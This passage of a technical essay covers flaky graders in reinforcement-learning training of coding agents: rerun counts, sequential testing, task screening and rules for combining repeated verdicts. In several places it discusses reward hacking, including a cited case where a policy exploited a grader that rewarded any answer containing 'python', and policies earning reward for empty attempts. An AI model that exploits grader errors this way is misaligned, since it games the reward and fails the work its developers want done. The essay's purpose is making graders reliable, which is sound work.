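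In *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues also used 10,000 runs, on 24 Java projects, and found 811 flaky tests. They estimate that 10 runs would have found 26% of them, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%. An earlier study had found 70 comparable flaky tests in the same versions of the code, in a different environment. The 10,000 runs, all in one environment, reproduced only 28 of those.

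These figures are for single tests, but a coding reward usually depends on a whole suite, which fails if any test fails. If a hundred tests each flake independently in 0.1% of runs, the suite's flake rate is 9.5%, and 30 runs give a 95% chance of detecting it. If the hundred tests always fail together, the suite's flake rate is only 0.1%, and the same chance of detection takes 2,995 runs. Real suites fall between these two cases. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, mostly because of network problems and unstable outside services.

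For *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) took 26 Java modules with flaky tests and ran each module's test suite 4,000 times. The median flaky test failed in fewer than 0.5% of runs, but the suites failed in 5.4% on average. It therefore usually takes fewer runs to detect instability in a complete grader than in a single test.

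Language-model judges tend to be stable on most outputs and very unstable on a few. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. About 30% of the pairs got the same verdict every time, while 8 of the 29 had flip rates above 20% for each judge. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some flips reflect a preference for one position. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability.

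Ayyagari also found that flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate on one benchmark was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where it changed its verdict at least once. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for leaderboards. Five runs would catch most comparisons that unstable, but they would miss an output with a 10% flake rate 59% of the time.

### Stopping early

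A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the first few already give a clear answer. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this test on AI agents, and it works equally well for graders.

The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, an unacceptable one and the chance of error it will tolerate in each direction. After each run, it adds to a score the logarithm of

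(probability of this verdict at the unacceptable rate) / (probability at the acceptable rate)

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 1%, the unacceptable failure rate is 10% and both error chances are 5%. A pass then adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095 to the score, and a failure adds ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.303. The team accepts the output if the score falls to ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 and rejects it if the score rises to 2.944.

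An output that never fails reaches the lower limit after 31 runs. If it fails once during those runs and never again, it needs 57 runs in total. Two failures in the first 19 runs lead to rejection. An output with a true failure rate of 1% takes about 40 runs on average, and one with a rate of 10% takes about 24. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 61 to keep both errors within 5%, and it accepts up to two failures. *AgentAssay* notes that no test with the same error chances needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test at either of the two rates. Outputs with rates around 4% take the longest because the evidence from passes and failures nearly cancels out, so it makes sense to cap the number of runs.

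An ordinary 95% interval is no longer valid if a team recalculates it after every batch and stops when it likes the answer. With five equally spaced checks, a standard 5% test raises a false alarm about 14% of the time. A valid sequential test, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines it, keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, no matter when the team stops.

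### Pooling tasks

Runs on other tasks also provide evidence. If hundreds of tasks with the same grader have hardly ever flaked, ten clean runs on a new one are more convincing than they would be in isolation. A beta-binomial model makes use of this by treating each task's failure probability as a draw from a beta distribution, whose parameters a and b the team fits to the failure counts of the whole pool. (Each task here has one fixed output, such as its reference solution.) After x failures in n runs, the estimate for a task is

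(a + x) / (a + b + n)

This is the same as starting each task with a failures in a + b imaginary earlier runs.

Suppose the pool gives a = 1 and b = 49, a mean failure rate of 2%. If a new task passes all ten runs, its estimated failure rate is 1/60, or 1.7%. The probability that its true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Without the pool, meeting the same tolerance took 59 clean runs. If the task fails one run in ten, its estimated failure rate is 2/60, or 3.3%, instead of 10%, and the probability that its true rate exceeds 5% is about 20%.

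The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that in a different pool, 96% of tasks never fail and 4% fail half the time. The mean is again 2%, but a task that fails one run in ten must belong to the second group, so the right estimate is 50%. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as this pool would give about 9%. Real pools can also be split this way. The failure rates that Kim and colleagues measured formed one cluster below 0.1% and another above 10%. A team should plot the failure counts before pooling them, and should keep different kinds of graders in separate pools, since a stable test suite is no evidence of how stable a language-model judge is.

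### Tiered budgets

For routine testing, Kim and colleagues suggest a few reruns for every code change, more each night, and the most before a release or for tests that have flaked before. The same idea works for graders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs have a flake rate of 10% and the rest are stable. Grading every output 60 times takes 60,000 runs. Grading every output five times, and then grading only those with mixed verdicts another 55 times, takes about 7,300. However, the second approach misses 59 of the 100 flaky outputs, because they get the same verdict in all five runs.

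Other signs of instability can help identify which outputs should get more runs. When a grader reports a probability as well as a verdict, outputs with probabilities near the cutoff are an obvious choice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one such grader five times on chemistry answers, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of those cases had an average probability within 0.1 of the 0.5 cutoff. For tests with a time limit, a running time close to the limit could be a similar sign.

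Existing records can also replace some new runs. In *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data*, Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the past results of 100 flaky and 100 stable tests from an industrial project. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 95.5%. The most useful inputs were how often a test's result had changed between runs and how much the code had changed recently. Without the code-change data, the score fell to 82.4%. Training logs can replace new runs only where they hold several verdicts on an identical output.

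### When runs are not independent

Suppose that k runs share a host, and that the verdicts of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the share of failures is then

f(1−f) × [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k

where f is now the true failure probability. With independent runs, the factor in square brackets would be 1. The k runs therefore provide as much information about f as

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent runs. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this effective number for pass-or-fail votes. As k grows it approaches 1/ρ, so with ρ = 0.1, no number of runs on one host is worth more than ten independent ones.

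*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the formula around to find how many correlated runs are worth n₀ independent ones:

n₀(1−ρ) / (1−n₀ρ)

To match 59 independent runs, a team needs 143 runs if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.01. If ρ is 0.02, no number of runs is enough, because they can't provide more information than 50 independent runs.

The team can estimate ρ by comparing how often two runs disagree on one host and on different hosts:

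ρ = 1 − (disagreement on a shared host) / (disagreement on separately chosen hosts)

If the rates are 16.2% and 18%, ρ is 0.1. Twenty runs on a single host are then worth 6.9 independent runs. Spreading them out recovers most of the loss:

| Arrangement of 20 runs | Runs per host | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| One host | 20 | 6.9 |
| Four hosts | 5 | 14.3 |
| Ten hosts | 2 | 18.2 |
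| Twenty hosts | 1 | 20 |

Different outputs graded at the same time can also fail together, which matters when GRPO compares their rewards. The same formula applies to panels of different judges that make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine such judges was worth about two independent votes.

The effective number describes how precise an average is, but it doesn't correct the detection formula, because failures that come in bursts leave long stretches without any. Gruber and Lukasczyk planned for this by splitting the 200 runs in each order into ten sessions of 20, on different machines and hours apart. The 2,158 flaky tests they attributed to infrastructure gave mixed results only between sessions, never within one, so for those tests 20 runs in a row were no better than one. Berndt and colleagues likewise collected up to 100 repeats of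 the SAP HANA tests in batches of 20, one batch each weekend, though mainly to use idle machines.

Lam and colleagues measured how many times in a row flaky tests fail, using 40 batches of 100 runs, each on a fresh virtual machine. They found that 87.8% of flaky tests never failed more than five times in a row. They recommend up to five reruns after a failure instead of the ten that Google uses, because the few tests with longer streaks would mostly fail all ten reruns too.

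One of the long streaks shows that a clean record can mislead. Three tests in one module each took a network port from a pool of 152 on every run and never released it. The first 50 runs on each machine passed and used up 150 ports. One test failed on run 51, and all three failed on every run after that. Someone who stopped after 50 runs would have put the upper limit on the flake rate at 5.8%. Using a fresh container for each run would have prevented the failures.

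The order of the tests can also affect how often a flaky test fails. Lam and colleagues ran 98 flaky tests in several orders, and 70 of them had failure rates that differed significantly between orders. They therefore advise running many orders a few times each instead of a few orders many times. This advice applies to a training grader only if the test order varies during training.

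## Screening tasks with repeated runs before training

Teams screen tasks for training by grading two outputs whose correct verdicts they already know. The reference solution must pass (often called the gold-patch check), and an empty attempt must fail (the no-op check). The gold-patch check alone would miss a grader that passes everything, and the no-op check alone would miss an environment too broken to run any test.

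The basic screen runs each check once. *daVinci-Env* (2026) runs its evaluation script first with only the new tests added, then with the fix as well, and *MEnvAgent* (2026) describes the same two steps. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) ran each project's full test suite before and after the fix and kept tasks in which at least one test changed from failing to passing.

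Running the tests only once before and once after the fix can also put the wrong tests on the grader's list, because a patch must pass every test that went from failing to passing. Suppose a test is unrelated to the fix and fails 5% of the time. It has a 4.75% chance of failing before the fix and passing after it, which would make it look like a test of the fix. Requiring three failures before and three passes after would reduce that chance to about 0.01%.

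The preview of the *SWE rebench V2* dataset on Hugging Face contains what looks like a related mistake. One task is to add newer PHP versions to a component that generates Docker files. The list of tests that should start passing includes one for an unrelated parser, and that test's name ends in its running time, `[0.12 ms]`. The running time was probably different before the fix, so the test had a different name and seemed to be new. A grader that looks for the exact name will rarely find it again. A second run of the reference solution would probably have exposed the problem.

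### What published screens discard

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran the reference tests for *SWE-Bench Pro* "several times" in each environment and dropped any problem that did not pass consistently. Human reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. The reference solution that failed one of Ding and colleagues' three runs came from this benchmark, so at least one task either got through the screen despite being unstable or became unstable later.

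In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each reference solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders, and admitted a task only if the outcomes were identical. Stable verdicts were especially important because their training method returns an agent to an earlier point in its work, has it take a different action, and credits the difference in final reward to the original action. A flaky verdict could therefore be mistaken for the effect of an action.

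This screening removed 166 of 2,438 candidate tasks (6.8%) from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of the candidates from SWE-rebench, two collections of tasks from real software projects. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depend on the order of items in a set, on Python's random hash seed or on the time zone. Shuffling gives a margin of safety, but it also discards tasks that would be stable with a fixed order and seed, so the 6.8% probably overstates flakiness under fixed settings.

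Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) has the largest set of published counts. The company, which runs infrastructure for AI training, screened several public task collections in fresh sandboxes. It retried failed reference runs up to ten times, made independent second passes, and ran the empty attempt more than once.

| Collection | Candidates | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% |
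| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80.4% |

These percentages reflect more than flakiness. The Multi-SWE tasks had to get through two reference passes and a filter that removed tasks counted as solved with no edits. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect dropped entire languages whose container images were broken. Other tasks in these collections failed because the expected test outputs had changed since they were recorded.

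It is also unclear from Prime Intellect's post which rule it applied to R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego. It retried failures "to separate flaky from deterministically broken", and describes the 4,522 R2E-Gym tasks as passing validation with ten retries, which suggests that one passing run was enough. But a diagram in the post lists flaky tests among the reasons for dropping a task. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect states that it used two independent reference passes and removed flaky tasks.

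### What each rule lets through

The ambiguity matters because the two possible rules have almost opposite effects on flaky tasks. Let q be the reference solution's pass probability, and assume that runs are independent. If the solution must pass all n runs, the task survives with probability qⁿ. If one pass in up to n runs is enough, the task survives with probability 1 − (1−q)ⁿ.

| Reference solution fails | 1 pass required | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 | At least 1 of 10 |
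|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of runs | 99% | 98% | 97% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 11% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 65% |

Keeping any task that passes at least once in ten attempts removes little except tasks that nearly always fail, so the rule is good for finding broken environments but much less useful for finding flaky graders. A team that logs every attempt can look for both with the same runs, by repairing or dropping tasks that never pass and flagging those with mixed verdicts. It needs to run all ten attempts, because if it stops at the first pass, a task that fails half the time has an even chance of showing no failure.

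Li and colleagues' rule keeps a task only if three runs of its reference solution give the same outcome. If the solution passes each run with probability q, the task survives with probability q³ + (1−q)³. As worded, the rule would admit a solution that failed all three runs, and one that fails 90% of the time would survive 73% of the time. The candidates had presumably already passed their collections' own checks, but a team that uses this rule on raw tasks should also require the runs to pass.

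In an invented pool of 1,000 tasks, the reference solution always passes on 900, fails 5% of runs on 60, fails half the time on 30 and always fails on 10. Requiring three passes in three runs keeps about 955 tasks, including 51 of the 60 mildly flaky ones and 4 of the 30 that fail half the time. The average failure rate falls from 2.8% to about 0.5%. Requiring only one pass in ten runs keeps 990 tasks, including essentially all of the flaky ones, and the average failure rate is still 1.8%.

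The number of flaky tasks that remain after screening depends on how often they fail, as well as on how many were discarded. If a task fails each run independently with probability q, three runs disagree with probability 3q(1−q). If every flaky task in the SWE-Gym pool failed half the time, the screen would catch 75% of them, so 166 discards would imply about 221 flaky tasks, of which 55 got through. If they all failed 5% of the time, the screen would catch only 14%, and about 1,000 of the 2,272 admitted tasks would still be flaky. Repeating the screen on the admitted tasks would help distinguish these cases, since it should discard about 41 more tasks in the first case and 142 in the second.

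The same arithmetic applies to the empty attempt, except that the correct verdict is now a fail. If the unfixed project passes 5% of runs, three no-edit checks will miss the problem 86% of the time, and the policy will occasionally earn a reward for doing nothing. A single pass in these checks should be enough to flag the task.

### Repair, drop or keep

A flagged task is worth repairing when the cause is in the environment, because one repair often fixes many tasks. Keeping Python's hash seed, the time zone and the test order constant would deal with most of the causes Li and colleagues found. They sent package downloads through a local mirror with frozen versions. For the few tasks whose tests make web requests, they recorded the responses during the reference run and replayed them in training.

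After a repair, the task should go through the whole screen again. A repair can turn a flaky error into a stable one. If a correct patch returns items in arbitrary order but the test expects a particular one, fixing the hash seed may make the patch fail every time instead of occasionally. Running the reference solution would not reveal this error if it happens to return the expected order under that seed.

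The best evidence that repairing tests can help comes from tests that were too loose rather than flaky. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a pipeline in which discarding defective test suites was the largest source of lost data. Strengthening the tests instead recovered 4,909 of 5,351 suites. The pipeline's developers then trained one model on 4,889 tasks with the original tests and another on the same tasks with the strengthened tests. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, higher than the other model scored at any point up to step 350.

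Dropping flaky tasks is simpler, and a team with tens of thousands of tasks may not need the few hundred it loses. But it changes the mix of tasks, because flaky tasks are not a random sample. Most of the 56 tasks that Prime Intellect dropped from R2E-Gym came from aiohttp and Tornado, two Python libraries for asynchronous web programming, and had tests sensitive to timing or the network. A policy trained on the remaining tasks gets less practice with that kind of code. Dropping whole languages from SWE-rebench V2 changes the mix much more.

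Strict screens also favour projects with small test suites. If each test independently fails 0.1% of the time, a task with 100 tests passes all three required runs 74% of the time, while a task with 1,000 tests does so only 5% of the time. Real failures are correlated, so the difference will usually be smaller, but it matters for pipelines that run a project's full suite, such as that of Badertdinov and colleagues. Grading with fewer tests would keep more of these tasks, though it would also miss some patches that break other parts of the project. Comparing task counts by project, language and suite size before and after the screen shows which kinds of task it removed. Li and colleagues report no such breakdown for their discarded tasks.

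The third option is to keep the task and label it. Badertdinov and colleagues attach diagnostic labels to each task, marking problems such as tests that expect an unstated function name or descriptions that depend on an outside web page. They suggest leaving such tasks out early in training and bringing some back later, but did not test this by training models on differently filtered sets. A language model assigns the labels from the task's contents, so the labels can help locate possible flakiness but do not measure it.

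A label should also record whether the task or the platform caused the failure. The full copy of the dataset in *SWE rebench V2* omits only three tasks, whose container images no longer exist. It keeps 68 others whose images Prime Intellect's platform could not convert, because a later change to the platform might fix them. The company's filtered versions exclude those 68, which makes sense for anyone training on that platform today.

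A team that wants to keep a flaky task needs to estimate its flake rate from new runs, because the runs that flagged the task will overstate the rate. With twenty or thirty new runs, the team can at least distinguish a task that fails occasionally from one that fails half the time. The first may be worth keeping with several grading runs per output, especially if it covers something rare in the pool. The second should be repaired or removed, unless it is valuable enough to justify many runs on every output.

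### What the reference solution cannot test

A screen measures q for the reference solution, but training depends on q for whatever the policy writes. Suppose a test has a ten-second limit and the reference solution takes six seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second. If running times are normally distributed, the reference solution will exceed the limit about three times in 100,000 runs. A correct patch that averages nine seconds, with the same standard deviation, will exceed it 16% of the time. No practical number of reruns of the reference solution would reveal this problem through failures, but its running times would show how much slower another solution could be before reaching the limit.

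Recorded web responses have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues match each request to a recorded response by its method, address and contents, so a correct patch that sends a slightly different request gets an error that the reference solution would never trigger. They exclude tasks where this happens, but they can detect it only after an output makes such a request.

The reference solution is also an unusually easy case for the grader, because the tests usually come from the same code change. Prime Intellect notes that such tests often check details like an error message's wording or a private function's name, which other correct patches may not match. The original patch passes these tests by definition, so the screen cannot detect when they consistently reject other correct patches.

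Some pipelines check for this problem separately. Deng and colleagues added to the task descriptions, where needed, the class and function names that the tests expect. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI agent listed the requirements that followed from the prompt and the starting code before it saw the hidden tests or the reference solution. The screen then checked for graders that accepted only some of the reasonable implementations. The Beam developers also repeated validation through the submission and grading path used in training, which can catch errors in how the system extracts and applies a patch. In *LEGO-RL*, about 2.5% of the inspected tasks had graders that applied the reference patch incorrectly.

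Selecting tasks by difficulty can raise the share of flaky ones again. The *LEGO-RL* pipeline started with 36,884 candidate tasks, and 21,681 remained after basic filters and checks of the environment and grader. A language model then attempted each remaining task four times, and the pipeline kept only the 2,699 that it solved one, two or three times.

Suppose the model always writes a correct patch for some task. With a stable grader, it passes all four runs, and the pipeline drops the task as too easy. If the grader fails correct patches 10% of the time, there is a 34% chance that the model will appear to solve the task only one to three times, in which case the pipeline keeps it. A hard task can also be kept if the grader occasionally passes wrong patches. Flaky tasks will therefore tend to make up a larger share of the selected pool than of the original one.

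The attempts from this step are also a convenient sample for a second screen, since a model wrote them rather than the project's developers. Regrading each saved patch would show whether a task's mixed results came from differences between the patches or from the grader. This would take far less time than making new attempts. In *LEGO-RL*'s training runs with one agent system, grading took an average of 36 seconds out of 920 per attempt.

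## How mean, majority and worst-of-k change the error rates

Some flakiness remains after screening, so teams may grade each output several times and combine the verdicts. If a grader passes 60% of wrong outputs on a single run, grading three times can lower that rate to 22% or raise it to 94%, depending on how the team combines the verdicts.

### One rule with an adjustable threshold

Suppose an output has pass probability q and its k runs are independent. The number of passes then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least m passes is

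P(at least m of k) = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1−q)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to j = k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k runs pass. Retry-until-pass, majority-of-k and worst-of-k all use this formula and differ only in m.

| Rule | Passes needed (m) | Chance of a reward of 1 | With three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry-until-pass | 1 | 1 − (1−q)ᵏ | 1 − (1−q)³ |
| Majority-of-k | more than k/2 | the sum above | 3q² − 2q³ |
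| Worst-of-k | k | qᵏ | q³ |

Mean-of-k has no threshold. Its average reward is q for any number of runs, and its variance is q(1−q)/k, which shrinks as runs are added. The mean-of-k reward also equals the average of the rewards from the k threshold rules. For example, an output that passes two of three runs gets 1 if m is 1 or 2 and 0 if m is 3, which averages to 2/3.

A team can also choose an m between these settings. Testo, a PHP testing framework, can run a test a fixed number of times and allow a chosen number of failures. Testo's *Repeat* page gives an example with ten runs and two allowed failures, which is an 8-of-10 rule. The default is two runs with no failures allowed, which is worst-of-2. If some runs fail but the test stays within its limit, Testo marks it as flaky, so the failures remain visible.

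Medicine and engineering use the same kinds of rules. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* describes treating a patient if all tests are positive, if any is, or if most are. For sensors that have equal error rates and err independently, *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) notes that the number of positive reports contains all the relevant information and that the best rule is a threshold on that number. For a grader, this means the order of the verdicts doesn't matter, so pass, fail, pass counts the same as fail, pass, pass.

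An even k needs a rule for ties. Majority-of-k requires more than half the runs to pass, so majority-of-2 is the same as worst-of-2, and majority-of-4 requires three passes. The tie rule can matter a lot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used four votes on each pair of answers, two for each order of presentation, to measure how lowering a judge's temperature affected its accuracy. Settling 2–2 splits by a coin flip instead of leaving them undecided shifted the estimated effect by 9.84 percentage points.

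### Two graders with three runs each

Suppose a strict grader and a lenient grader each fail 5% of correct outputs, but the strict one passes 10% of wrong outputs and the lenient one passes 60%. Language models that check proofs can be this lenient. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) argues that a judge is unlikely to find the error in a wrong proof on any one reading. If the judge finds it 40% of the time, the proof passes the other 60%.

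The table assumes that runs are independent and that q is constant among correct outputs and among wrong outputs. For mean-of-3, the error columns show the average reward that correct outputs lose and wrong outputs gain.

| Rule | False failures, both graders | False passes, strict | J, strict | False passes, lenient | J, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 10% | 0.850 | 60% | 0.350 |
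| Mean-of-3 | 5% | 10% | 0.850 | 60% | 0.350 |
| Majority-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.965 | 64.8% | 0.345 |
| Worst-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.1% | 0.856 | 21.6% | 0.641 |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 0.01% | 27.1% | 0.729 | 93.6% | 0.064 |

With the strict grader, majority-of-3 reduces both errors. Worst-of-3 almost eliminates false passes but nearly triples false failures, so J hardly changes. With the lenient grader, majority-of-3 makes false passes more common, and worst-of-3 is much better. Retry-until-pass has the lowest J for both graders, and it passes almost everything with the lenient one.

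For each grader, the J values of the three threshold rules must average to the J of a single run, because mean-of-3 is the average of the three rules and has the same average reward as one run. So if one threshold raises J, another lowers it, and extra runs improve J only if the team picks a suitable threshold.

Under worst-of-k, too many runs can also lower J. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) that when every run must accept a proof, extra runs can add rejections but never remove them. False passes therefore fall and false failures rise with each added run. J peaks at 0.893 with two runs for the strict grader and at 0.696 with five runs for the lenient one, which by then fails 23% of correct outputs.

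### When a majority vote helps

Majority-of-3 changes an output's chance of passing by

(3q² − 2q³) − q = q(1−q)(2q−1)

This is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it. For any odd k of three or more, a majority vote likewise makes the more common verdict more likely. It therefore reduces both error rates if correct outputs pass more than half the time and wrong ones pass less than half the time.

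The lenient grader does not meet the second part of this condition. Majority-of-3 raises its pass rate by 4.3 percentage points on correct outputs and 4.8 on wrong ones, so J falls slightly. J can still rise when the condition isn't met, if the pass rate rises more for correct outputs than for wrong ones. For example, if correct outputs pass in 70% of runs and wrong ones in 55%, majority-of-3 adds false passes but still raises J from 0.15 to 0.21.

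If the threshold is badly placed, adding runs makes the combined verdict worse. Majority-of-9 raises the lenient grader's false-pass rate to 73% and lowers its J to 0.27. If the team instead requires eight passes in nine, false passes and false failures both come to about 7%, and J rises to 0.86. Both error rates approach zero as independent runs accumulate, provided the required share of passes lies between the pass probabilities of wrong and correct outputs, which are 60% and 95% for the lenient grader.

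The condition applies to each output separately, so the average false-pass rate doesn't determine whether majority voting helps. A grader with a false-pass rate of 10% might pass every wrong output 10% of the time, or it might pass one wrong output in eight 80% of the time and never pass the rest. Majority-of-3 lowers the rate to 2.8% in the first case but raises it to 11.2% in the second. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as k grows, the false-pass rate under majority voting approaches the share of wrong outputs that pass more than half the time, plus half the share that pass exactly half the time.

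Iyengar also shows that a majority vote lowers the share of passing outputs that are correct if it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than correct passes. For the lenient grader, it multiplies false passes by 1.08 and correct passes by 1.045, so the share falls slightly.

Iyengar tested this condition on recorded verdicts from eight language-model judges, picking a judge at random for each vote. Unlike reruns of a single grader, these votes also include disagreement between judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so J stayed at about 0.42. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges had voted to accept, so adding votes could not correct those mistakes.

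The same judges and rule that gave no benefit on the other benchmark clearly helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With nine votes, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. When the system chose at random among the accepted answers out of 64 candidates, the nine votes raised its success rate by 4.8 points.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

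The best m depends on how common correct outputs are and how much each error costs. Let g be the pass probability of correct outputs, b that of wrong ones and π the share of outputs that are correct. An output that passes x of k runs provides evidence of strength

L(x) = (g/b)ˣ × [(1−g)/(1−b)]ᵏ⁻ˣ

This is the probability of x passes from a correct output divided by the probability of x passes from a wrong one. A reward of 1 has the lower expected cost when L(x) exceeds

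R = [(1−π) × cost of a false pass] / [π × cost of a false failure]

This is the standard Bayesian test for choosing between two hypotheses. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes it for sensors. When g > b, L(x) rises with every extra pass, so m is the smallest x with L(x) > R.

For zero, one, two and three passes in three runs, L is 0.0002, 0.029, 5.0 and 857 for the strict grader, and 0.002, 0.025, 0.31 and 4.0 for the lenient one. If half the outputs are correct and both errors are equally bad, R is 1, and the threshold is two passes for the strict grader and three for the lenient one. These thresholds also maximize J, because J gives equal weight to the two error rates. A team that maximizes J is therefore acting as though R were 1.

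If the two errors cost the same, the share of correct outputs determines which rule makes the fewest mistakes:

| Rule with the fewest wrong rewards | Strict grader: share of outputs that are correct | Lenient grader: share of outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fail every output | below 0.1% | below 20% |
| Worst-of-3 | 0.1–17% | 20–76% |
| Majority-of-3 | 17–97% | 76–98% |
| Retry-until-pass, up to 3 | 97–99.98% | 98–99.8% |
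| Pass every output | above 99.98% | above 99.8% |

Suppose only 20% of outputs are correct. An output that passes all three runs of the lenient grader is still slightly more likely to be wrong than correct. Failing every output would minimize mistakes but would also give the policy nothing to learn from, so the team needs more runs or a better grader. Five passes in five runs would raise the chance that the output is correct to about 71%.

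The best threshold can also change during training. If the policy improves from 10% to 50% correct outputs, the best rule for the strict grader changes from worst-of-3 to majority-of-3.

The threshold also shifts when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If a false pass is ten times as harmful as a false failure and half the outputs are correct, R is 10 and the strict grader should use worst-of-3. Training results suggest that false passes are worse. Gupta and Joshi report that in code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, a policy trained with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes. Training with error-free rewards gave a score of 20.8.

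False passes are especially harmful when the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. If such an error occurs independently on each run, the trigger would work 87.5% of the time under retry-until-pass with three runs, 50% under majority-of-3 and 12.5% under worst-of-3. The choice of rule could therefore affect whether a trigger is reliable enough for the policy to learn.

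Teams often can't assign a weight to each error, but they can set a limit on one and minimize the other. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for research problems where correct solutions are rare. It caps the share of valid solutions that the grader may reject, then chooses the vote threshold that removes the most invalid ones. A 5% limit on false failures would rule out worst-of-3 for the lenient grader, but requiring seven passes in nine runs would meet it. The grader would then fail 0.8% of correct outputs and pass 23% of wrong ones.

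Nie and colleagues also found that extra votes eventually stop helping. More votes give a better estimate of each output's pass probability, but moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. If some wrong outputs pass as often as correct ones, no threshold can separate them.

A team can estimate g and b from the same labelled outputs it uses to measure J. Checking how q is distributed within each group also helps, since two graders with the same averages can need different thresholds.

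### Outputs that work only some of the time

The calculations so far treat each output as either correct or wrong. But some outputs, such as a patch with a race condition, work only some of the time. Suppose a patch works in 70% of runs and the grader judges every run correctly. The patch's average reward is 0.70 under mean-of-3, 0.78 under majority-of-3 and 0.34 under worst-of-3.

| Share of runs in which the patch works | Mean-of-3 | Majority-of-3 | Worst-of-3 | Retry-until-pass, up to 3 |
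|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule for combining verdicts determines how much reward the policy gains by making its code more reliable. Making a patch that works 90% of the time fully reliable adds 0.27 to its average reward under worst-of-3, 0.10 under the mean, 0.03 under majority-of-3 and 0.001 under retry-until-pass. If a patch fails with a small probability u, it loses about 3u of reward under worst-of-3 and u under the mean, but only about 3u² under majority-of-3 and u³ under retry-until-pass. Majority voting treats occasional failures as noise, which is right only when the grader, rather than the patch, caused them.

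Worst-of-3 gives little reward for improving a very unreliable patch. If a patch goes from working 10% of the time to 50%, its average reward rises by 0.12 under worst-of-3, compared with 0.40 under the mean and 0.47 under majority. A policy that rarely writes working code may therefore get too little reward under worst-of-3 to make early progress.

How much reliability should count depends on how people will use the output. A script that converts a data file once may need to work only once, since its user can run it again if it fails, but code in a web server has to work every time. Similarly, Jarmak suggests requiring all k of an agent's attempts to succeed when the work has to finish without supervision, and accepting any success when a person can choose among the results. Jarmak also warns that with a larger k, the grader has more chances to block good work by mistake.

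A few runs are not enough to detect occasional failures reliably. Under worst-of-3, a patch that works 90% of the time still gets full reward 73% of the time. Reducing that to below 5% takes 29 runs. But if the grader fails sound patches on 1% of runs, requiring 29 passes would reject a quarter of them.

Verdicts alone don't show whether the patch or the grader is unreliable, so a team that wants to reward reliability should first make sure its grader gives consistent verdicts on outputs known to be reliable. Otherwise it will penalize sound patches for the grader's failures.

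### Retries and lucky passes

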